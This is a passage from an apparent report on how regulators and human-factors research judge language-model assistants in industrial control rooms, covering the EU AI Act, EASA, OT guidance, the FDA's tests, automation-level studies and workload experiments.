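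The high-risk duties themselves begin later than lawmakers first planned. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 and for the product route to 2 August 2028. These dates are fixed, whether or not the technical standards are ready. (The regulation changed the Act on several points, so a company should take definitions from the amended text.)

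An assistant already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply to it falls under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Suppliers often replace language models, and it is not obvious when a new model counts as a significant design change. Since 2 August 2026, users must know when they are dealing with an AI system, whatever its risk category.

### EASA: how much help, and who verifies it

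The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in its 2024 guidance, grades AI on three levels by how much of a task passes from the person to the machine. At level 1 the AI assists a person, at level 2 the person and the AI work as a team, and level 3 is advanced automation. Level 1 includes software that helps a person gather or analyse information (1A) and software that helps the person decide or choose an action (1B). The level and the seriousness of a potential failure together determine how much evidence an applicant has to supply.

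These rules are still developing, so a company that applies the scheme to a control room is working from a draft. EASA put forward a formal proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and a proposed Issue 03 of its guidance in June 2026.

The log summary, the alarm explanation and the recommended response all assist a person, so all three are at level 1, with the recommendation at 1B. The severity of a failure distinguishes them better than the level does. An unnoticed mistake in a recommended response can lead to a release of flammable liquid within minutes, while a mistake in the log summary usually causes harm only if something else also fails.

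EASA states, more usefully for a control room, that a tool may need no qualification (formal evidence that it is fit for its job) if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. DO-178C, the standard for software on board aircraft, follows the same principle. It requires qualification if a tool removes, shortens or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. If the check would catch every error, the safety of the result depends on the check, and the company does not need to examine the tool.

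"Fully" means that every output is verified, so a supervisor who samples one permit in ten does not meet the requirement. "Independently" rules out having the same assistant check its own output, and perhaps also a reviewer who works only from the assistant's draft. The supervisor who lists the valves from the drawing before reading the draft comes close to meeting both requirements. Fully checking the log summary means reading the whole log. It is also unclear what counts as fully verifying free text, because a sentence can be accurate and still give the wrong impression.

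### The nine agencies: where a language model belongs in the plant

In December 2025, the American agency CISA and eight other cybersecurity and security agencies, from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. The guidance is voluntary and does not override any legal duty.

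The agencies locate AI with the Purdue model, a common way of dividing an industrial company's networks into layers:

| Layer | What it contains | AI that the agencies describe there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and valves | A source of data for training predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small predictive models, for example to detect anomalies |
| 2 | Control and display systems for one process or line | Models that warn operators of early signs of equipment trouble |
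| 3 | Site-wide supervision and stored plant data | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations that support operators' decisions |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents, for example to improve work processes |

Predictive models typically run in layers 0 to 3, and language models in layers 4 and 5, where they may work on data that the plant exports. This describes typical practice and does not forbid anything. The chemical plant's assistant would fit the description if it read copies of the manuals and logs on the business network.

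However, an operator at a layer 2 display can read an answer from layer 4 and act on it at once. The layers help show whether an attacker could reach the controls through the assistant, which is a main concern of these agencies, but they are much less useful for judging whether a wrong answer could affect the controls through the operator. The entry for layer 3 allows recommendations to operators but does not specify whether a language model may write them.

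In a list of risks elsewhere in their guidance, the agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments, because AI may be unreliable and can hallucinate. The guidance uses "safety" to mean the physical safety of the process.

CISA and the other agencies justify the sentence by saying that invented answers would give operators incorrect information for their decisions. This applies equally to an assistant that only advises, although a supplier could argue that the sentence, read literally, allows one as long as the operator decides. The sentence should probably be read to mean that the operator must be able to reach the decision on other grounds, because an operator who simply carries out the assistant's recommendation has in effect let the assistant decide.

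The agencies also recommend training staff to check AI outputs against other sources, such as a separate temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. In the chemical plant, an operator who reads in the AI's output that a sensor is faulty could compare its reading with a second thermometer's before dismissing the alarm.

### The FDA: can the professional review the basis?

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device. Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify, a program must meet four conditions:

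- It does not process medical images, signals from diagnostic devices or patterns in such signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she does not have to rely primarily on them.

Software that fails a condition is still legal, but it counts as a medical device, so the FDA's usual requirements apply unless the agency decides not to enforce them.

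The fourth condition is the most relevant to control rooms. The FDA's guidance, finalised in 2022 and revised in January 2026, explains what a professional needs to review the software's recommendations, including a plain description of how the software reaches them, the evidence behind the software and the patient data it used. The agency has also treated urgent decisions as a reason for software to fail the test, because a clinician who must act at once has no time for that review.

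At the chemical plant, this means that the same alarm explanation could pass on a quiet afternoon and fail during an upset with 15 alarms sounding. An assistant gives the operator something to review if it cites the relevant page of the manual and lists the readings behind its explanation, but not if it only names a cause. A fluent account of the model's reasoning isn't enough either, because that account is also generated text and may not reflect how the model arrived at the answer.

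The FDA had been wary of software that gives a single recommendation where a clinician might expect several options. Under the 2026 revision, it intends not to enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Copying this concession in a control room would be risky, because some faults, such as the loss of cooling that Vyas and Mercangöz simulated, may have no single remedy.

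The first condition also has a parallel in the plant. An assistant that reads only manuals and logs resembles the software Congress meant to exempt. An upgrade that lets it interpret live trends from the column would make it more like software that analyses a heart trace, which is not exempt however well it explains its output.

It remains unclear how much review is enough. The condition concerns whether the professional *can* review the basis, and a program may meet it even if few of its users ever do. (Whether they do is a matter for the section on why operators stop checking.)

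### Three roles under five tests

The table applies the tests to the assistant that reads manuals and logs but cannot send commands, in a setting where an automatic trip backs up the operator. The AI Act entry assumes a control room in a listed sector, such as gas supply. EASA's and the FDA's tests apply only by analogy. None of these bodies has ruled on these roles, so the entries are interpretations.

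| Test | Log summary | Alarm explanation | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR 5469 | Level C, because an omission can change how often the plant needs a trip | Level C, or arguably A2 if the operator's response is part of a safety function | The same levels, with a more direct effect |
| AI Act | Probably not high-risk, as preparatory work | Disputable, because it may materially influence an urgent decision | Probably high-risk if the supplier intends it for dangerous situations |
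| EASA | Level 1A; no qualification if someone compares it with the full log | Level 1A or 1B; no qualification if someone always confirms the cause from other evidence | Level 1B; no qualification if someone verifies every step before acting |
| OT guidance | Fits the usual place for language models if it works on exported logs | Acceptable as support if the operator can confirm it from the instruments | Almost certainly unsuitable if the operator relies on it for a safety decision |
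| FDA | Passes if the operator can easily open the log, though omissions stay hidden | Passes if the operator sees the evidence and has time to review it | Fails in an upset, may pass for planned work |

The tests become stricter from left to right, roughly as an experienced operator would expect. The log summary column is the least reassuring on omissions, because only EASA's full verification would reliably find a line the assistant left out. Several of the tests help a reader examine only what the assistant wrote, by tracing a statement to its source or reviewing the grounds for a recommendation.

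### Where the tests agree

The five schemes agree most clearly that the consequences of an error matter. TR 5469 separates level C from level D by whether the AI can affect a safety function, even indirectly. The AI Act's definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers people, and EASA asks for more evidence where a failure would be more serious. The nine agencies object to language models in safety decisions because of what a false answer could do to the plant. The FDA's four conditions depend less on severity, although urgency matters because a review takes time. None of the five schemes treats an assistant as harmless just because it cannot issue commands.

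Independent verification also has broad support, but the schemes differ in how much they require. Under the FDA's test, the professional must be able to review the basis for the output. EASA requires someone to verify the output every time. An assistant that links each explanation to the relevant readings could satisfy the FDA's condition, yet fall far short of EASA's if operators open the link only one time in five. EASA's version is the better guide for a control room, because an error that operators could have found still reaches the plant if nobody checks for it.

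The AI Act gives verification the least weight in classification. Human review appears in only one of the four exceptions to the high-risk category, the one for detecting patterns in decisions. Outside that exception, a supplier cannot take a system out of the category simply by promising that a person will check it.

### Intended purpose and actual use

These sources disagree most about whose description of the AI's role counts. The AI Act starts from the provider's stated purpose, and the FDA's test also depends on intended use. TR 5469 focuses on the AI's place in a particular system, and the nine agencies address the companies that run the plant.

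The difference matters for the storage tank where the company replaced the printed alarm instructions with the assistant. If the supplier sold the assistant as a tool for searching documents, that still accurately describes what the supplier intended. But the tank's safety depends on the response to an alarm, and the assistant now supplies part of that response with no backup.

The assistant's stated purpose is document search, which would probably pass, but it is being used in a safety-critical role that no language model should have under the nine agencies' advice. If the tank belonged to a gas supplier, the company might also have changed the assistant's purpose and so taken on the provider's duties under Article 25. It is unclear whether a gradual change of habit that no manager approved would count as such a change.

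A supplier's certificate or declaration can therefore settle only part of the question. The company also needs its own written account of each role, listing the questions operators may ask the assistant, the source they must check before acting, and the barrier that remains if they do not check. In the storage tank example, no barrier would remain.

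## Which part of the operator's task is handed over

When a company lists what its assistant may do, words such as "search" and "summary" are poor guides to how much of the operator's thinking the assistant takes over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offer a better description in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, which divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

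When the level rises in the chemical plant's column, the operator starts with acquisition, collecting the level reading, the flows in and out, and any log entries about the instruments. In the analysis step, the operator works out from these that the column is filling up, although the transmitter shows a normal level. The operator then chooses to cut the feed, and carries out the choice by closing a valve.

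A machine can take over each stage to a different degree. At the decision stage, software might list every possible response, recommend one, act unless the operator objects, or act without asking. The stages are also fairly independent, so software can make the diagnosis automatically and leave the decision entirely to the operator.

### The six roles

| Role | Stage it appears to belong to | Stage it can reach in practice |
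|---|---|---|
| Searching procedures | Acquiring information | Choosing an action, if the operator describes a fault and the assistant picks the procedure |
| Summarising the shift log | Acquiring information | Analysing, because a summary selects what matters |
| Drafting a work permit | None, since it looks like paperwork | Choosing, because the draft lists the valves to close |
| Explaining an alarm | Analysing | Choosing, if the explanation leaves only one sensible response |
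| Recommending a response | Choosing | Choosing |
| Sending a command | Carrying out | Choosing as well, unless the operator picked the command |

How the operator phrases a question affects how much of the task is handed to the assistant. An operator who types "Show me the start-up procedure for the standby feed pump" is asking for a document, while one who types "The column pressure is climbing and the condenser is warm, what should I follow?" is asking for a diagnosis and a remedy. If the assistant answers the second question with the procedure for a fouled condenser, it has provided both, even if it shows the page word for word.

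The log summary is the easiest role to misjudge. It involves analysis, but it can look like acquisition because it brings the night's events to the morning operator. To reduce sixty log entries to six lines, the assistant has to judge which entries matter. "Column steady overnight" is an assessment of dozens of readings. "Level recovered after the transmitter check" suggests a cause where the log may only record two events in sequence.

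A list that quotes every entry mentioning the level transmitter word for word supports only acquisition. The operator knows the rule that produced the list and can guess what it would miss, such as an entry that calls the instrument "the level gauge". Nobody can write down an equivalent rule for a summary, so a company that wants help only with acquisition should ask its supplier for filtered extracts.

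### Out of the loop

The out-of-the-loop problem is the drop in performance when people have to take back a task that a machine has been doing for them. People who supervise reliable automation look at the process less often. They also remember what they worked out for themselves better than what they merely read. When the automation fails, they start with weaker situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. (They may also have lost some skill, which a later section covers.)

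An assistant that only writes text can leave operators out of practice, although discussions of this problem usually concern machines that control something, such as an autopilot. A morning operator who has read the assistant's log summaries for six months still works the valves, but no longer has much practice in picking out the important lines of a log. If the assistant is unavailable one morning, the operator has to read the full log while also running the plant.

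The best-known attempt to measure the trade-off is a 2014 meta-analysis, which statistically pooled the results of 18 earlier experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, with a higher degree meaning that the machine took over a later stage, or more of the same stage. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later defended the meta-analysis against critics in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Three of them were among the meta-analysis's four authors.

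Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so the researchers ranked each experiment's versions from least to most automated and its results from worst to best. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between the two rankings. A tau of +1 means that performance improved with every step up in automation, and −1 means that it worsened with every step. Tau measures only how consistently performance moved in one direction, so a tau of −1 could describe a small loss or a large one.

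In routine work, more automation generally went with better performance (average tau +0.51 over 16 experiments). When the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, more automation tended to go with worse performance (−0.34 over nine experiments). Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29 over 11 experiments). *The higher the tree, the harder it falls* (Wickens, 2021) compares automation to a tree that does more damage when it falls if it is taller, hence the name "lumberjack effect".

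The losses seemed to grow most when automation went from analysing information to helping choose an action. Six experiments compared automation that only informed people with automation that also helped select the action. Across these experiments, the average tau was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. The researchers concluded that people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever they may have to take over. They found no safe middle setting, since each further step of automation seemed to add some risk.

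The −0.90 is based on little evidence. Judging from the results listed for each experiment, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, with values of about −0.82 and −1. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. It is sensible to become more careful at the boundary between analysing and choosing, but the evidence does not establish a sharp threshold there.

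The meta-analysis also predates language models, and it mostly studied complete breakdowns, where the operator knows that the automation has stopped working. An assistant more often fails by giving a wrong answer in the same confident style as a right one. The meta-analysis counted following wrong advice, and missing problems that the automation did not flag, as signs of poor situation awareness. The −0.29 is therefore probably the most relevant figure for an assistant, but it is a weak average, because four of the 11 experiments found no effect and two found that awareness improved.

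Most of the experiments used students, so it is unclear whether trained operators would suffer the same losses. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested this in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, where expert operators performed realistic control tasks in a full-scope simulator, and did not find the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment did not properly test the effect. In a separate exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with another critic of such models that the results of working with automation probably depend on more than how people process information.

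Both sides could be partly right. A control room has alarms, written procedures and usually a second person, any of which may make up for one operator's incomplete understanding of the situation. These safeguards would hide the effect in a realistic simulator without removing its cause. If so, an operator working alone at night is more exposed than a full crew, and a company should not assume that results from one apply to the other.

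### Do people and AI decide better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, instead compared a person working with an AI against the person alone and the AI alone. They searched 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported all three. These papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, contained 106 experiments with 370 measured effects.

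They expressed each effect as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for deciding tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
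| The same, for creating tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| The same, where the person alone beats the AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beats the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Together, against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 to +0.74 |

In deciding tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, while in creating tasks they produced open-ended content such as text or images. The gain for creating tasks is estimated from only 34 effects and could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes a good deal of routine filling-in, which a machine can do as well as a person can. In most of the deciding tasks, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then had to choose which answer to use.

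People seem to be good at deciding when to trust an AI's answer only if they know the subject better than the AI does. In one set of experiments, the AI was 73 percent accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. On the birds, people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average.

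The headline result sounds worse for a control room than it is. A chemical plant is not going to leave the assistant in charge, so the alternative to an operator with an assistant is an operator without one, and the last row of the table covers that comparison. If scores follow a normal distribution, a g of 0.64 puts the average assisted person ahead of about 74 percent of unassisted people. (The individual results varied widely, so a given plant could still see a loss.)

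The experiments also don't show that drafting is safe, even though it counts as creating. They measured average quality or accuracy, but a work permit that lists only nine of the ten valves can be dangerous even if everything else in it is correct.

Most of these experiments used models now several generations old. *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration* (Yang and Ma, 2026) describes newer evidence, which is mixed. In some clinical settings, people and AI together have outperformed both individual experts and the AI alone, but language models tested on combining research evidence remained too unreliable to work without supervision.

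Yang and Ma worry most about experts who rely on AI reasoning in a neighbouring field, where they cannot judge it. This fits the contrast between birds and hotel reviews. An operator who has run the column for ten years can probably spot a poor explanation of a column alarm, but may miss a poor explanation of why an electrical relay cut the power to a pump.

They also tested whether models can take the user's expertise into account. They gave four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a profile of the user's expertise and recorded how often the models stepped in, for example by pointing out their uncertainty. When the profile described a specialist in language technology, the models stepped in on one of 30 computing questions and on all 30 medical and legal questions. They stepped in on all 30 computing questions when the profile described a literature professor. The pilot shows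 that models can adapt their warnings to a stated profile, but it had no human participants, so it doesn't show that these warnings improve anyone's decisions.

### The case for moving closer to decisions

There is a serious case for letting an assistant help choose actions, although the evidence so far might suggest otherwise. Models keep improving, while operators on a night shift will be about as fallible in ten years as they are today. In Alhazmi's simulations, a language model already did better than the basic control loops alone. If an accident happens after a company has switched off recommendations, and the assistant would have recommended the right response, the rule meant to protect the plant has contributed to the accident. The accident report is unlikely to say so, because investigators seldom look for advice that the operator never received.

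The meta-analysis of human-AI combinations found that where the AI alone was better than the person, giving the person the final word made the result worse than the AI's own. If assistants become better than operators at diagnosing upsets, leaving the decision to the operator could cause errors instead of preventing them.

This argument holds for average accuracy, but in a plant one mistake in a thousand may do nearly all the damage, whereas mistakes about hotel reviews are all equally serious. An operator who wrongly overrules the assistant several times a year, and once in a career rightly refuses to restart a pump, may lower the average accuracy and still make the plant safer. Before taking away the operator's power to overrule the assistant, a company would need evidence about the assistant's rare errors, which is much harder to obtain than an average score.

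### How many trials it takes

Suppose operators ask the assistant how to respond to upsets 50 times a year, and nothing else would stop a wrong answer. If the company will tolerate one serious mistake in 200 years, the assistant can give only one wrong answer in 10,000.

If the assistant's true error rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below p, the company needs enough trials that an assistant with an error rate of p would get through them all without an error at most 5 percent of the time:

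(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3 / p

| Error rate to rule out | Error-free trials needed | Time at 10,000 uses a year | Time at 50 upset questions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 1 day | 7 months |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 11 days | 6 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4 months | 60 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3 years | 600 years |

One error in the series raises the last requirement from about 30,000 trials to about 47,000. Too few upsets occur in service to provide that many trials, so the company would have to write test questions, and someone would have to know the right answer to each. Marking 30,000 answers at five minutes each takes 2,500 hours.

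The trials also have to be independent. A supplier can easily produce 30,000 questions by writing 100 versions of each of 300 questions. If the assistant gets all versions of a question right or all of them wrong, because it retrieves the same document each time, the company has in effect run only 300 trials. An error-free result then supports a claim that the error rate is below about 1 in 100.

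Making the test questions representative is harder still. Suppose one question in 100 concerns an upset, the assistant answers one in 200 of those wrongly, and it makes no other mistakes. Its overall error rate is 1 in 20,000, comfortably within the target, but its error rate on upset questions is 100 times higher. A claim about upsets therefore has to be tested on upset questions, and the engineers who write them can include only the upsets they have thought of.

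An update to the model can invalidate all of this work. The new version may be better on average and still fail on questions that the old one answered correctly, so strictly the count starts again from zero. New standing instructions or a reorganised document collection can have the same effect. This is a problem for the argument from better models, which relies on improvements that arrive through updates. A company that adopts each improvement as it comes out cannot also accumulate years of evidence about a single version.

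### When the case still holds

The requirement is lower if an independent barrier exists. In an earlier example, the column's overfill trip failed once in 100 times the plant needed it. If the trip fails independently of the assistant, an assistant that is wrong once in 100 times gives a combined failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Showing that the assistant is wrong no more than once in 100 times takes 299 error-free trials instead of 29,956. A supplier and a plant could manage that together, and perhaps repeat the trials after each update. The calculation fails if the assistant's mistake can also disable the trip, for instance by recommending a bypass.

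Nobody asks operators to prove a figure of 1 in 10,000, so it is unfair to require it of an assistant. If the plant would rely on a fallible operator anyway, the assistant only has to make that operator better, but showing that it does also takes evidence. If operators choose the wrong response in 5 percent of simulated upsets, and the assistant reduces this to 2 percent, a company needs roughly 600 upsets with the assistant and 600 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Several plants with similar equipment could pool their simulator sessions to reach that number. They should also record which mistakes occur, because an assistant that prevents ten small errors but introduces one disastrous one may not be an improvement.

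Planned work is the easiest place to let an assistant recommend actions. If it proposes how to switch from one feed pump to the other next Tuesday, an engineer has days to check each step against the drawings and can reject the proposal without loss. Asking the assistant during an upset may also be justified if the written procedures do not cover the fault and the operator can undo the suggested step. For example, the operator might cut the feed a little and watch whether the pressure falls. Bypassing a trip on an assistant's advice would be reckless, because it removes the protection the plant needs if the advice is wrong.

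## When an assistant lowers workload and when it adds to it

An operator who asks the assistant for help during an upset has to type the question, read the answer and check it while the alarms keep coming. The assistant is worth using only if it saves more work than it adds. This saving, which suppliers tend to promise, is hard to establish because nobody can observe workload directly and a tool can feel easy to use without saving time.

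### How researchers measure workload

Workload is how much mental effort and time a task demands relative to what the operator can give. Five alarms that are routine for an operator with ten years' experience on the column may overwhelm a trainee. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to estimate workload: from people's performance, their own reports, and their physical responses.

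To measure performance, researchers often add a secondary task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. An operator who is fully occupied with the column responds late or not at all, which can reveal that they are close to their limit even when the main task still looks fine. But the extra task adds to the workload, so a plant would be unlikely to want it on a live shift.

The most common questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. *A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection* (2025) describes how the control room crew of a nuclear plant filled it in after each simulated scenario. The questionnaire has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. A high score on the performance scale means the person feels the task went badly. The original version weights the scales by how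 much each mattered to the respondent, but many researchers use an unweighted average.

Suppose an operator rates mental demand at 80 out of 100, physical demand at 10, time pressure at 70, performance at 40, effort at 60 and frustration at 40. The average is 50. If an assistant reduces frustration to 10 and changes nothing else, the average falls only to 45. A small experiment could easily miss that difference, although the operator would notice it. Conversely, a less frustrated operator may report a lower workload while spending just as long on the task.

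Physical signs of workload include heart rate, pupil size, the electrical conductance of the skin and blood flow in the brain. They don't depend on memory or opinion, but they are noisy and sometimes conflict. In one of the control room experiments described below, people with AI support had a lower pulse, which suggests less stress, but higher skin conductance, which usually suggests more. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, consider such data most helpful when combined with an assessment of whether the operator can respond to a critical alarm. *Evolution of Workload Demands of the Control Room with Plant Technology*, which reviews the problem for nuclear plants, also recommends combining several measures of workload with one of situation awareness.

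People usually perform best at a moderate workload, so a low workload score isn't always good. They miss signals and make mistakes when they have more to do than they can manage, but their attention drifts when they have too little to do, and they may be slow to notice that the level in the column has started to climb. An assistant that takes over the log on a quiet night could therefore lower the operator's workload and make the plant less safe.

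### The time balance

The simplest test of an assistant is whether it saves time once the operator has checked its answers and repaired its mistakes. It does if

time without the assistant > asking + checking + error rate × time to repair

Suppose an operator needs 12 minutes to find a procedure by hand. Asking the assistant takes one minute and checking its answer takes three. One answer in ten is wrong, and it then takes 14 minutes to put things right, two to discard the answer and 12 to search by hand after all. The average is 1 + 3 + 0.1 × 14 = 5.4 minutes, less than half the original time. (These figures are illustrative, like the others in this calculation.)

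If the check takes ten minutes instead of three, the total is 12.4 minutes and the assistant no longer saves time. The break-even point is a check of 9.6 minutes. Checking time matters more here than the model's accuracy. Even if the assistant never made a mistake, the task would take 11 minutes with the ten-minute check, because the operator cannot know in advance that a given answer is right.

If the operator skips the check, the task seems to take one minute, but the errors remain and someone will discover them later, when they usually take longer to fix. Compared with the three-minute check, skipping saves time only if a missed error adds less than 44 minutes of work on average, since 1 + 0.1 × 44 also comes to 5.4. Replacing a pump seal that has run dry takes far longer than that, even if nobody gets hurt.

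So if an assistant saves time only when operators skip the check, the company has given it the wrong role. A manager can find this out before buying anything, by timing the check for each role:

- For a procedure search, the operator opens the cited page and compares the pump's tag number, the version and the steps. This is much quicker than finding the page, so the role can pass.
- For a log summary, the full check is reading the log, so the summary can save time only if some of the log goes unread.
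- For a work permit, the assistant saves little except typing if the supervisor lists the valves from the drawing first.

The log summary fails this test, even though it is one of the jobs suppliers most like to offer. A company could keep the summary alongside the full log if it accepts that the summary will save no time. For other roles, a good display can make checking quicker, as a later section explains.

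### Experiments in a simulated formaldehyde plant

The most detailed control room experiments on this question come from the Politecnico di Torino and its partners in Ireland, Denmark and Austria. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) divided 92 volunteers, most of them master's students in chemical engineering, into four equal groups. Each volunteer handled three faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms.

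| Group | Alarms sorted by priority | Procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | On paper | No |
| 2 | Yes | On paper | No |
| 3 | Yes | On screen | No |
| 4 | Yes | On screen | Yes |

In the first fault, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the nitrogen valve itself failed, so the participant had to switch to a slow backup and reduce the pump's power in the meantime. In the third, a temperature control failed, which led to a flood of alarms. The participant was supposed to call a supervisor and then watch the reactor temperature while someone repaired the fault on site.

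The AI combined a probabilistic model of the plant, built from physical equations, with several programs that had learned control settings by trial and error. It was not a language model. Its panel showed the likely cause, a short list of steps and an exact setting, sometimes before the alarm sounded. If the learned setting fell outside the probabilistic model's recommended range, the panel showed only the range. A conversational assistant usually has no such check on the numbers it writes, and its user has to think of a question first. The results are therefore better evidence about how people work with advice than about how good a language model's advice would be.

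*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) compared 25 people who had the AI with 23 who had only on-screen procedures. The AI group reacted and responded faster in the first two faults, but not significantly faster in the third. The AI group also performed better overall, but the experimenters graded performance by how quickly people cleared the low-pressure alarm, so the grade is mostly another measure of speed.

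The abstract reports that the AI reduced cognitive workload, but this claim is stronger than the results. The groups did not differ significantly in average NASA-TLX score, mental demand, time pressure or effort. Only frustration was clearly lower with the AI. Heart rate was also lower, but the difference was borderline significant in one test and not significant in another. The AI seems to have made the work less annoying and somewhat faster, but not less demanding.

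The two groups rated their own situation awareness about the same in a questionnaire, but the AI group did significantly worse when experimenters asked questions during the task and scored the answers. If both results are right, people who follow advice may not notice that they understand the plant less well.

The second measure, however, used different questions for the AI group. According to the list that Amazu and colleagues published, the experimenters asked most participants which alarm they should verify first and why it had sounded, but asked the AI group what the AI's suggestion was about and whether it was clear. Someone who understood the plant well could score badly on the AI group's questions because the panel was confusing. The loss of awareness is plausible, since eye tracking showed the AI group looking at the suggestions more than at the procedures, but the experiment does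 not measure it cleanly.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) appears to analyse the same two groups again, so it is not independent confirmation. It is useful because it separates the results for a single critical alarm from those for an alarm flood. In the flood, the AI group became less accurate, reported a higher task load, opened more written procedures, took longer to act and strayed further from the recommended settings.

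One reason may be that the recommended setting kept changing during the flood, because the ideal cooling temperature rose and fell in waves. A person busy with other alarms could not keep up. Abbas and colleagues suggest either letting the automation act by itself in such cases or having the operator handle them manually. Letting it act by itself would turn the adviser into a controller, which would need the same evidence as any other safety-critical function. A simpler remedy would be advice that stays valid for several minutes, even if slightly less than ideal.

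### What the participants did with the advice

In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report that several participants did not notice the AI's suggestion at first, and many forgot to press the button to acknowledge it. Some skipped important steps while using it and failed to solve the problem.

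Other participants tried to follow the AI's steps and the on-screen procedure at the same time. Both covered the same fault in different words, and some thought they conflicted. These participants performed worse, trusted the AI less and in some cases stopped using it. The same could easily happen with a language model that rewrites a procedure in its own words, because the operator has to work out whether "isolate the feed" and "close the inlet valve" are the same step.

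This complicates the time balance, because a careful operator should compare the advice with the procedure, and in this experiment that comparison confused people. Two texts are much easier to compare when one quotes the other, which is another reason for an assistant to show procedures word for word.

Many participants preferred the written procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to go through them properly. That seems reasonable, but it means these participants relied on the AI's advice most when they were least able to check it.

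The largest benefit in these experiments came from something much simpler than AI. In the first fault, people whose alarms were not sorted by priority gave the display an average of 2.8 for helping them tell urgent alarms from minor ones. The three groups with red, orange and yellow priorities gave it between 4.3 and 4.4. In the third fault, the group without priorities gave only 2.2. Adding the AI made no significant difference to this rating or to the ratings of the alarm list and the procedures. (Participants rated the AI separately.)

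Moving the procedures from paper to a screen did not clearly help either. *Human Factors in Alarm Response Procedures* compared the two with 46 participants, and people using paper had slightly better situation awareness and preferred it. A plant should probably sort out its alarms before paying for an assistant to explain them.

Older work is more favourable to decision support. Abbas and colleagues summarise a 2012 experiment in which a program helped 32 graduate students identify the right procedure for faults in a simulated nuclear plant. Errors and decision time both fell by 25 percent, and the students reported less mental workload. The program only matched symptoms to a procedure, and users could check its answer by reading that procedure.

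Most participants in each of these studies were students. Experienced operators know many responses by heart, so they may gain less from advice and may spot a bad suggestion sooner.

### Language models in industry and in the cockpit

Researchers have only recently begun to measure workload in comparable tasks with language models. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compared a chatbot with a conventional dashboard for industrial decisions. Participants reported lower mental workload with the chatbot, and their decisions were about as accurate overall. They saved time only on the simpler tasks.

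*Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), an exploratory study, helps explain this pattern. Participants liked the chatbot best for finding data, filtering it and doing sums. Someone who wants to know which of six pumps used the most power last week can ask the chatbot one question, whereas on a dashboard they have to find the right view, remember several values and compare them. But when participants doubted an answer, the chatbot added to their mental burden, even if it had felt fast.

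A chatbot reduces the time an operator spends asking for information, but doubt about its answers increases the time spent checking them. A simple answer raises little doubt and is easy to confirm. A complex answer may depend on several values that the chatbot left out but the dashboard shows, in which case the operator has to open the dashboard anyway.

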